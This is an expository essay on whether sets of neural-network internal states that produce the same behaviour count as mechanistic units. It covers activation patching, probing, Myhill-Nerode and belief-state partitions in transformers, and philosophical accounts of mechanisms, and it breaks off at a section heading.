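# Whether internal states that produce the same behaviour form mechanistic units in neural networks

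## What it means for internal states to be behaviourally equivalent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list at a given layer for a given input is the network's internal state, or activation, at that layer. Different internal states often lead to the same output. For example, a language model will complete both "The Colosseum is in" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome", although its internal states differ. A behavioural equivalence class is the set of all internal states from which the remaining layers produce the same behaviour.

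Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, and they want to describe a network in terms of parts that contribute to that computation. A behavioural equivalence class could be such a part, or it could be just a label that an observer puts on a mixed collection of states, in which case the explanation lies in the separate computations that produced them.

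### Layers, the residual stream and patching

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which the layers then update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream. One part of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text as well as the same position, but not from later ones (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). After the last layer, unembedding converts the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and these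 scores give the probabilities of the next token.

Cutting a network at some layer divides it into the upstream computation before the cut and the downstream map after it, which is the function from an internal state to the output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) writes such a map as F_p(X), the output obtained by replacing the residual stream after the first layer, at the last position of a prompt p, with the vector X and running the remaining layers. The map depends on p because later layers also draw on the other positions through attention, so the same vector can lead to different outputs in different prompts. A downstream map is therefore specific to one layer, one position and one surrounding context.

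Running the network onward from an inserted state is called patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the standard method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how far the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" move. Lincroft's group built a browser tool for doing this by hand. In their demonstration, moving the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the completion from Rome to Paris.

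Patching also tests equivalence directly. If replacing h with h′ leaves the behaviour unchanged, the two states are equivalent in that context. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measure, the indirect effect, which is the value of an output metric in a normal run minus its value after an intervention changes an intermediate variable. When that variable is the whole state at the cut, an indirect effect of zero means that the old and new states are equivalent under that metric.

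### The definition

Let F be the downstream map, with its output expressed as whatever counts as the behaviour, for instance the most probable next token. Two internal states h and h′ are behaviourally equivalent, written h ~ h′, when

F(h) = F(h′).

This relation is an equivalence relation because it is reflexive (every state is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if h is equivalent to h′, then h′ is equivalent to h) and transitive (if h is equivalent to h′ and h′ to h″, then h is equivalent to h″). *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) sets out how any function splits its domain into classes, each containing all the points with the same value. The class for a behaviour k is its preimage, F⁻¹(k) = {h : F(h) = k}. The classes form a partition, which means that every state lies in exactly one of them, because F gives each state exactly one value.

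The definition does not restrict the shape of a preimage. The ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Under a single ReLU, the preimage of 3 is just the point 3, the preimage of 0 is all numbers up to and including 0, and the preimage of −1 is empty. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes the same range of cases for full ReLU layers.

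*A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) reconstructs such classes for a small trained network that recognises handwritten digits. Each class holds all the images that the network assigns to the same digit with the same probability. An image can change in some directions without leaving its class, and a path along the other directions ended in an image that the network classified as a 9. These classes contain inputs, but the same construction works for the states of a hidden layer if the network is split at that layer instead of at the input.

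### Two detectors

For example, a toy network might take small pictures that contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. Its hidden layer has two units, a and b. Unit a is 1 if there is a vertical bar and 0 otherwise, and b does the same for a horizontal bar. An output unit y fires when a + b > 0.5. The network may also have a second output unit, z, which fires when a − b > 0.5.

| Picture | State (a, b) | a + b | y | a − b | z |
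|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal bar | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both bars | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If y is the only output, the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form one class, although three different pictures produced them through different detectors. If z is also an output, (1, 0) separates from the other two, even though the detectors and pictures are the same. In the terms of *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the partition for y and z together is finer than the partition for y alone, because it separates every pair of states that the other separates and at least one more.

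Patching a to 0 for the picture with both bars changes the state to (0, 1), and y still fires. Yet a can affect y, since switching it on for the blank picture is enough to make y fire. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this case as an OR gate and point to a counterpart in real transformers, "backup" attention heads that take over a task when an experimenter disables the head that normally performs it. A patch that has no effect therefore shows that the states before and after the patch share a class in that context, but not that the patched unit is idle.

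The table lists only the natural states, which are the states that pictures produce. But the downstream map is defined for any pair of numbers, and an experimenter could insert (0.3, 0.4). Over the whole plane, the class on which y fires is the half-plane above the line a + b = 0.5. This class contains infinitely many points, only three of which are natural states.

### Equal, or nearly equal

Requiring exactly equal behaviour sorts internal states into distinct classes, but if the behaviour is fine-grained, almost no states may share a class. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the network's parameters. This function is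 real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of parameter values with measure zero. Nikolaou's group gave parameter values for which it is not zero, and showed that gradient descent from a random start does not end in the measure-zero set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

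The equivalence classes depend on how behaviour is defined. Prompts that differ only in their last token share the rest of their context and hence a downstream map. If the behaviour is the exact final vector, each prompt's state is alone in its class, at least among the natural states that these prompts produce. If the behaviour is the top token, OLMo-1B, one of the models that Janiak and colleagues studied, has at most 50,304 classes, one per vocabulary item, to cover a space of 2,048 dimensions.

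A natural compromise is to count two states as equivalent when their outputs differ by no more than some tolerance ε. This relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. Suppose three states give the word "Rome" probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and ε is 0.10. The first state matches the second, and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16. The tolerance therefore produces overlapping groups and doesn't determine which class the middle state belongs to.

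The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where researchers merge the states of an environment to make learning easier. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes the condition for merging from equality to similarity and still bounds the resulting loss in performance, so near-equality can be good enough in practice. But similarity alone does not yield classes. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such a relation between whole abstractions, notes that it is not transitive and induces no partition, and adds a labelling procedure to obtain one.

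Some such addition is unavoidable, and the downstream map does not determine which one to use. One can cut the range of outputs into fixed bins, say at every tenth. That restores transitivity, but 0.199 and 0.201 then fall into different classes while 0.101 and 0.199 share one. One can join all states that are connected by a chain of small steps, but if the output varies continuously, a chain may span the whole range and put every state in a single class. Or one can pick some reference states and assign every other state to the reference with the nearest output, but the classes then depend on the references.

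If the outputs of the states under study fall into clusters that are each no wider than ε and more than ε apart, the tolerance relation is transitive on those states, and every sensible method returns the same classes. Whether language models come close to this is an empirical question. Janiak's group use the term "stable regions" for parts of activation space within which the output barely changes, and these regions are interesting partly because they bear on that question.

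### Decoding by the network and decoding by a probe

Interpretability researchers often study internal states by training a probe, without using the downstream map. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines probing as training an auxiliary predictor, often a linear one, to recover a labelled property from an internal vector. A probe P also sorts states into classes, each containing the states for which P gives the same answer, and these classes need not match the classes of F.

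A probe can distinguish states that are behaviourally equivalent. If the toy network's hidden layer had one more unit, c, that recorded the brightness of the picture but connected to no output, a probe could recover the brightness perfectly. The downstream map would not depend on c, so states that differed only in c would always be in the same behavioural equivalence class.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) probed and patched the states in each layer of a vision transformer trained to count objects in simple images. In the final layers, a probe could recover the count from the states at the objects' positions with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those states no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the states at the same positions could change the prediction, even though a probe recovered the count from them much less reliably.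 Both mismatches appeared across 20 pairs of images, though the model is small and the images are artificial.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence for language models. They broke a true/false probe down into interpretable features and removed different sets of them from the model. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones the model used.

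A probe that recovers the correct answer when a model answers wrongly cannot show where the information went. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on the final layer did this with an accuracy of 0.739, and takes the result as support for information being "present but not used". Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) explain the limitation in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the internal state be Z itself, and let the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. A probe of the state is right on every error, but Z can also be read exactly from the scores, so no information is lost between the state and the scores. The states Z = 0 and Z = 1 are therefore equivalent if the behaviour is the chosen answer, but not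 if it is the pair of scores.

They also tried the comparison on a trained model, Pythia-1.4B. On 193 trials that the model got wrong at the end of its training, a decoder fitted to the final state had no detectable advantage over one fitted to the scores of the candidate answers. With only 20 training examples per class, the test was weak and could have missed a real difference.

Some methods decode a state using parts of the model itself. The logit lens, which the PatchLens tool uses, applies the final unembedding to an intermediate layer's state to show which tokens the state is closest to. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) groups two later methods, tuned lenses and Patchscopes, with the logit lens. These methods are closer to the network's own processing than a trained probe is, but they do not compute the full downstream map F. Lincroft and colleagues caution that a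 token that ranks highest at layer 10 may be gone by the last layer.

### States, parameters and whole networks

"Behavioural equivalence" also has an established use for parameters, the learned weights that stay the same from one input to the next. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, call two parameter settings equivalent when they induce the same predictive behaviour. Their standard example is a permutation of hidden units together with their outgoing weights. If a and b swap places in the toy network, along with their connections, a vertical bar produces the state (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), but every picture still gets the same output. Elhage and colleagues describe a continuous version for transformers, in which rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

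Equivalence between internal states is a relation between two vectors at the same place in the same network, with the weights and the downstream map held fixed. Two states can be equivalent even if the inputs that produced them have nothing in common, whereas equivalent parameter settings must produce the same output for every input.

The relation between whole networks is looser still. Two networks may compute the same function with different numbers of layers, so they have no common activation space in which to compare their states. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) points out that even networks with the same architecture and function can have completely different activations, and it concludes that arguments from the outputs of hidden neurons are unsafe. This objection applies less to equivalence classes than to individual neurons. If a rotation Q turns each state h into Qh, the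 matching downstream map F′ satisfies F′(Qh) = F(h). So Qh and Qh′ are equivalent in the rotated network exactly when h and h′ were equivalent in the original. The rotation changes the coordinates of each class, but the class still contains the states of the same inputs.

### Three claims in one question

Asking whether a behavioural equivalence class is "real" conflates three claims. The geometric claim is that the class forms a single connected region of activation space. The causal claim is that the class functions as a unit in the network. The deflationary claim is that the class merely summarises the upstream computations that happened to produce its members. The geometric and causal claims are easy to confuse because a well-defined region looks like a component, but neither claim implies the other.

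A class of states that produce the same behaviour can be connected without being a mechanistic unit. Suppose the output of the two detectors is now the plain sum a + b, with no threshold, and an experimenter calls the output "high" above 0.5. The high states form a connected half-plane, but the output rises smoothly across the line at 0.5 and no component of the network responds to that line. The class exists only because the experimenter drew the line there. In the original network with both y and z, the half-plane on which y fires is also connected, but z distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1) inside it, so any later step that depends on z will treat members of the class differently. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* has a parallel case in a five-state decision process. Once two of the states have been merged, the same action from the merged state leads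 to different places depending on what happened earlier, so the merged state cannot serve as a step in an account of how the process unfolds.

Conversely, a disconnected class can play a causal role. If the output is rewired so that y fires when a and b differ by more than 0.5, that is, when the picture contains exactly one bar, the class becomes two half-planes separated by a strip, and no path inside the class leads from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If everything later in the network receives only y, a patch that moves the state from one half-plane to the other changes nothing downstream, but a patch that moves it into the strip switches off y and whatever depends on it. Later layers therefore respond only to whether the state is in the class.

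*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies small trained transformers that track the changing state of an algebraic system and give the same predictions for some of its states. It tests whether the classes formed by these states have a causal role in the network. The average activations of the classes usually lay in a small subspace, and replacing the part of the activation in that subspace transferred the predicted class at that position. A separate test checked whether the replacement also changed later predictions, because a class can determine the current output without the network carrying it forward.

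Whether a class is a mere summary, as the deflationary claim says, depends on whether upstream details still make a difference once membership in the class is known. Dependence on the upstream computation is not enough to make a class a mere summary, because a network's input determines its internal state, so membership in any class depends on that computation. In the network whose output fires for exactly one bar, which bar the picture contained has no further effect once the state is known to be in the class. In the network with both y and z, the upstream details still matter, because someone who knows only that y fired cannot tell whether z fired without finding out which detectors were on.

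## How the classes change with the behaviour that is counted

The classes depend on how behaviour is defined, so asking whether a class is part of the mechanism requires specifying which behaviour defines it.

### From coarse to fine

Internal states that produce the same next-token probabilities also produce the same most probable token, but the reverse isn't always true, so grouping states by their probabilities gives a finer partition than grouping them by top token. The same reasoning orders five kinds of behaviour from coarsest to finest.

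| What counts as behaviour | Two states share a class when |
|---|---|
| Top token | the same token is most probable next |
| Next-token distribution | every token has the same probability of coming next |
| All continuations | every possible continuation has the same probability |
| Response to interventions | the outputs also match after any change an experimenter makes to later inputs or to other parts of the network |
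| Internal readouts | chosen internal variables match as well as the outputs |

For example, if a network has perfectly learned a language with only two sentences, "a x c" and "b x d", it predicts "x" with certainty after both "a" and "b". The states after "a" and "b" therefore share a class if the behaviour is the top token or the next-token distribution. They belong to different classes if the behaviour is the whole continuation, because "a" is followed by "x c" and "b" by "x d". The states after the two complete sentences share a class even when the behaviour is the whole continuation, since nothing follows either sentence.

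Some pairs of partitions cannot be ordered because neither is finer than the other. If the behaviour is the last letter of the sentence, "a" and "a x" belong to one class, and "b" and "b x" to another. The next-token partition puts "a" with "b" and separates "a" from "a x".

The next-token partition also has a defect that the continuation partition lacks: the current class and the next token are not always enough to determine the next class. Someone who knows only that the text so far is in the class containing "a" and "b", and then sees "x", cannot tell whether "c" or "d" comes next. *Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, proves more generally that any summary of the past must be at least as fine as the partition by all valid continuations if it gives the valid next actions and can be updated from each new action without rereading the past.

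If two states of a language model give exactly the same probability to every continuation, they also agree on what follows any token that an experimenter forces into the text. This is because the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Only an intervention inside the network can separate the two states. For example, switching off one of the two detectors separates a picture with one bar from a picture with both.

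Counting continuations also means extending the downstream map to later positions, because a transformer's state at one position can affect outputs at later positions through attention. The last layer's state, however, affects only the next-token prediction, so at that layer the next-token partition and the continuation partition are the same. In the two-sentence language, the last-layer states after "a" and "b" could be identical without harming the network's predictions, provided that earlier layers kept the two letters distinct and attention made that distinction available at "x".

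### Histories that no continuation tells apart

The idea of sorting pasts by their possible futures comes from the theory of formal languages. Two strings are Myhill-Nerode equivalent under a language if adding the same ending to both always gives two strings in the language or two strings outside it. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads one token at a time and moves between a finite number of states. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that such a machine can recognise a language exactly when the language has finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such machine has one state per class. The two-sentence language has six classes of valid text: nothing yet, "a", "b", "a x", "b x" and a finished sentence. A seventh class holds every string that cannot begin a sentence. Sorting the valid texts by their allowed next tokens gives only five classes, because "a"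 and "b" allow the same next tokens.

Computational mechanics, a theory of what optimal prediction requires, applies the same idea to probabilities. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same conditional distribution over all futures:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that researchers have extended causal states to systems that receive inputs, and that reinforcement learning researchers arrived at a similar idea, predictive state representations, which define a state by what it predicts.

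No experimenter can try every continuation, so a measured partition also depends on which tests are run. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) defines two histories as equivalent when every policy in a limited set, acting over a limited horizon, gives the same probabilities for later observations after either history. A smaller set of policies therefore distinguishes fewer histories.

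All of these definitions classify histories, whereas a behavioural equivalence class contains internal states. A network that predicts perfectly must eventually respond differently to histories in different classes, but it can map two histories in the same class to different vectors. Experiments are needed to determine whether its states reflect the classes at all.

### States with the same next token and different futures

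Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If η is the belief state, written as a row, then after a token x it becomes

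η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the results, and dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities total 1.

One of their illustrations is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. The two belief states are therefore in the same next-token class, even though they give different probabilities for later tokens.

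Shai's group tested whether a trained network keeps such states apart. They used a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the belief states and measured the distance between each pair of states in the map's output. These distances closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but only weakly matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). Fitting the map to the belief states was bound to favour them to some extent, but no linear map could have separated states with the same next-token prediction if the network had merged them.

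The map worked only on the combined activations of all layers, as no single layer held the whole arrangement. The last layer represented it poorly, which fits that layer's role, since distinctions that don't affect the next token have no further use there. In a simpler process, whose belief states can be identified from their next-token predictions, the arrangement was still present in the last layer.

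Shai and colleagues explain that training on the next token alone would preserve such distinctions because a difference that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and a network that had discarded it would then predict worse. They cite a theorem that shows this for recurrent networks, which carry everything forward in one state. They hypothesize that the same holds for transformers, and their results support this. They did not test whether the network uses the belief states to compute its predictions.

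Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied that question in six open language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, and decoded the belief states from the activations with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better linear estimate of the belief state than the true next-token probabilities did, so the models held distinctions that the next-token partition leaves out.

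Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the activations at the last ten positions with ones that stood for a different belief state, and the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied. A random belief state had no such effect. But a belief state determines the next-token probabilities, so editing the belief state usually changes those probabilities too. They therefore tried edits that leave the current next-token probabilities unchanged. These edits changed what probes could decode in later layers, but the paper leaves open whether they also change predictions at later positions. The finer distinctions are therefore known to be present in these models, but it is not yet known whether they affect later behaviour.

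The match is weaker on text that resembles ordinary language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports on a model trained on documents with a hidden variable that takes eight values. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the decoded belief gave the right value 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer.

### Testing the classes from outside

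The Myhill-Nerode classes can also be used to test a model from its outputs alone. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares trained models with known automata. Its compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Its distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are valid after only one of them after that history and not the other.

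Next-token accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. "Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" shows this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Nearly all boards allow the same next moves, so a model can treat them all alike and rarely make a mistake. A model that allowed exactly the right next tokens after every history would also get every continuation right, because a continuation is a chain of next tokens, but a model that is right almost every time might not.

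Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, some on shortest paths between two points and some on random walks. Nearly all of the models' top predictions were legal turns, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. Yet the model trained on shortest paths scored 10 per cent on the compression test, and the one trained on random walks scored 50 per cent. The random-walk model scored 100 per cent when the test covered only the next token, so some histories that were equivalent for the next token were not equivalent over longer continuations.

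The random-walk model passed the distinction test almost perfectly, but its classes were too fine because it split histories that belonged together. The shortest-path model also merged states that it should have separated, and it allowed only 20 per cent of the continuations that should tell two states apart.

The compression test is strict, because a pair of histories fails if any of 30 sampled continuations passes a probability threshold of 1 per cent after one history but not after the other. Some failures may therefore reflect small differences near the threshold. But the scores coincided with a practical weakness. When random legal turns replaced about one in ten of each model's choices, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 8 per cent, while the random-walk model's routes all remained valid.

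The training data also mattered in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games scored 98 per cent for compression, and one trained on championship games scored zero, although both nearly always chose legal moves.

### Models that generalise by legal next moves

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which states a model treats alike when it learns something new. They made 100 small datasets in which every true state of a game had a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. They then looked at the labels the copies gave to new inputs. If two inputs in different states often received the same label, the model was not distinguishing those states, at least when generalising.

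In Othello, two different boards can have the same legal next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, the transformer scored 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different moves. All five architectures tested showed a gap in the same direction, both in Othello and in a simpler game of moving along a line. In a separate experiment, when a model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board got it wrong, the board it produced often still had the right set of legal moves.

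These results suggest that the transformer is biased towards the coarse partition. However, it still distinguished many boards with the same legal moves, since the score of 0.458 is well above zero.

The same researchers trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, but when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different and meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the model's division of space into thousands of unrelated tokens. With continuous coordinates and added noise in training, a transformer that saw only the last two positions encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999. One that saw 100 positions encoded the force less well (about 0.9), but encoded the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Two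 successive positions are enough to fix an ideal orbit, so both networks could group histories by the futures they lead to in the same way while encoding different quantities. This evidence comes from probes, so the networks may not have used these quantities.

### How far the findings conflict

Shai's group found networks that keep apart states with the same next-token distribution, while the 2025 experiments by Vafa and colleagues found models that tend to merge states with the same set of legal next tokens. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups used different partitions and different tests. Grouping states by legal next tokens is coarser, since two states can allow the same tokens with different probabilities. Shai's group used a linear map to recover distinctions from activations, which can succeed even if fine-tuning on a new task, the test Vafa and colleagues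 used, makes little use of those distinctions.

The last layer may explain some of the rest. Distinctions that are irrelevant to the next token can fade before the output, as they did in the RRXOR network, and a model learning a new output from a few examples may rely mostly on the distinctions that remain in the last layer. None of these experiments tests this explanation, which predicts that fine-tuning from a middle layer would show less bias towards the next-token partition than fine-tuning from the last layer.

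The distinctions a network represents also depend on the size of the task and how well the network has learned it. Shai's networks learned processes with three to five hidden states almost optimally, while Othello has a vast number of possible boards. A network that predicts imperfectly can lose distinctions that an optimal one would need. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that networks represent the continuation partition, or that they represent only the next-token partition.

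### When internal variables count as behaviour

The last row of the table comes from a debate about consciousness. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) start from a purely external equivalence, under which two states are the same if they give the same outputs for every sequence of future inputs. They object that this ignores internal mechanisms, since a lookup table could have the same outputs as a brain. Their replacement, mechanism-enriched equivalence, treats two states x and x′ as the same only if

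ρ(x)(a, ω, J) = ρ(x′)(a, ω, J) for every a, ω and J.

Here a is an intervention on the system, ω is a sequence of future inputs and J is a set of variables to read, which may be internal. The function ρ gives the values of those variables over time. If J contains only the output and the only interventions are ordinary inputs, the definition reduces to the external one.

Their worked example has two bits, x and y. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1. The output is x. A recurrent machine with two registers, a circuit with separate components for every time step, and a lookup table can all produce the same outputs. But an experimenter can hold y fixed in the recurrent machine by acting on one register, while in the circuit they must act separately at every step. A plain table has no component that corresponds to y.

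This example separates whole systems, but it does not show that internal readouts split the classes within one system. In the recurrent machine, the present output reveals x and the next output reveals y, so outputs alone distinguish all four states. Internal readouts split a class only when an internal difference never affects the outputs. The brightness unit in the toy picture network is such a case, and reading it would split every class by a variable that does not affect the outputs.

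Kanai and Ma try to exclude cases like this by admitting only interventions and readouts that belong to the system's own organisation, and requiring the components involved to play an active part in its dynamics. A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), distinguishes between labels that an observer imposes, partitions that a theory proposes, and a level of detail that the system's own dynamics pick out. They argue that only the last can identify a computation that belongs to the system. But several partitions at different levels of detail can meet their conditions, and Kanai and Ma leave open how to choose among them.

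A very fine partition can still be behavioural. The continuation partition is defined only by inputs and outputs, so whether anything inside a network corresponds to it remains an open question. Interventions inside the network are a mixed case, because the experimenter still compares outputs but needs access to the internals to produce them. If the classes are defined by internal readouts, they match something inside the network partly by definition, because the states in each class must agree on some internal variable. In the extreme case, the readout is the whole activation vector, so each state has its own class and the partition no longer groups anything.

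Internal readouts are more informative when researchers don't use them to define the classes. Researchers can define the classes by outputs alone and then check whether the internal variables follow them, which neither definition guarantees. The result may also depend on which layers of the network they examine. In Shai's RRXOR experiment, the layers taken together distinguished states with the same next-token prediction, but the last layer had lost much of that structure.

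## What a set of states must do to count as part of a mechanism

Checking whether a network's internal variables follow its behavioural classes requires a standard for when a set of states counts as part of the mechanism. Philosophers of science have developed several accounts of mechanisms, mostly with cells and brains in mind.

### Parts and what they do

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In the chemical signalling between neurons, the entities include transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities include diffusing and binding. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can specify that activity. Machamer, Darden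 and Craver consider it "artificial and impoverished" to describe a mechanism only by its entities, inputs, outputs and changes of state.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (*Explanation*, 2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its component parts, their operations and their organisation. An operation typically involves an active part and a passive part that the operation changes. In the heart, the contracting chambers are the active part and the blood they move is the passive part.

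On either account, a behavioural equivalence class is not a part, because it is a set of vectors and a set doesn't perform activities such as contracting or binding. The obvious parts of a transformer are its attention heads and other components, which operate on the internal state much as the heart operates on blood. Interpretability researchers often make the same distinction. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph made up of some of the network's neurons and the weighted connections between them, and does not include sets of states in that definition.

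But the basic unit in the same survey is the feature, formally defined as a direction in activation space, which is not a component either. Biological mechanisms also involve the conditions that parts are in, not only the parts. A neuron is depolarised when the voltage across its membrane has risen above its resting level. Countless arrangements of ions give the same voltage, and certain channels in the membrane open in response to that voltage regardless of the arrangement. This is compatible with Machamer and colleagues' account, in which entities engage in activities by virtue of some of their properties. A class might play the same role as depolarisation, as a condition of the internal state that makes later components do one thing instead of another.

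Such a condition is one value of a variable M, where M(h) is the class that contains the state h. In the two-detector network with y as its only output, M has two values, one for states that make y fire and one for the rest. Whether the classes are mechanistic then depends on whether the network's components respond to M or M is only something an observer can calculate. No accepted definition of a mechanism settles this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers of mechanism have generally avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions.

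### Changing a whole and changing its parts

Craver later proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to the mechanism behind a system's behaviour. The part belongs if intervening on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes what the part does. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the example of a mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The leaves fold because certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. Blocking the potassium channels affects the folding, and touching the plant affects the potassium, so the release of potassium seems to pass the test.

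Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the second half of the test is impossible to carry out. Craver uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of intervention, under which an ideal intervention on X may affect Y only through X. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes, so anything that changes the folding also changes the cells. On the usual view, a whole does not cause what its own parts are doing at the same time, so this influence must reach the cells by a path that does not go through the folding. The touch is therefore a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, and not an ideal intervention on the folding. The same reasoning applies to every whole whose behaviour depends in this way on its parts.

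Class membership raises the same difficulty, since M(h) cannot change unless h does. To move a network into the "Paris" class, an experimenter has to insert a particular vector from that class, and that vector has many other properties. If a later component then behaves differently, one of those other properties may be responsible.

Baumgartner and Gebharter keep mutual manipulability but add a further criterion, fat-handedness, which requires that every intervention on the whole also change some of its parts. They treat the two together as indirect evidence that the parts make up the whole. This evidence is uninformative for a class, because the class variable M is by definition a function of the vector h. It remains open whether anything depends on M apart from the particular vector. An experimenter can test this by inserting many different members of the same class and checking whether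 they have the same effects.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) answered the critics in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* with a new account, in which a component lies causally between the input and the output of a process. Their criterion combines three experiments: suppressing the component while supplying the input, stimulating the component directly, and supplying the input while observing the component. The component must show the same kind of activity, in an overlapping range, in all three.

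Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, constructed a small system that meets the criterion even though the input never affects the output through the component. The system has a background condition with three settings. The input affects the component only in the third setting, and the component affects the output only in the first two. The system still meets the criterion because each experiment succeeds in at least one setting.

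In a language model, the rest of the prompt is a background condition of this kind. Experiments on one set of prompts might show that the input determines which class a state falls into, and experiments on another might show that the class affects a later output. Together, these results would not establish that the class connects input to output in any single prompt, so experimenters need to test both links in the same contexts.

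### How much detail belongs in a cause

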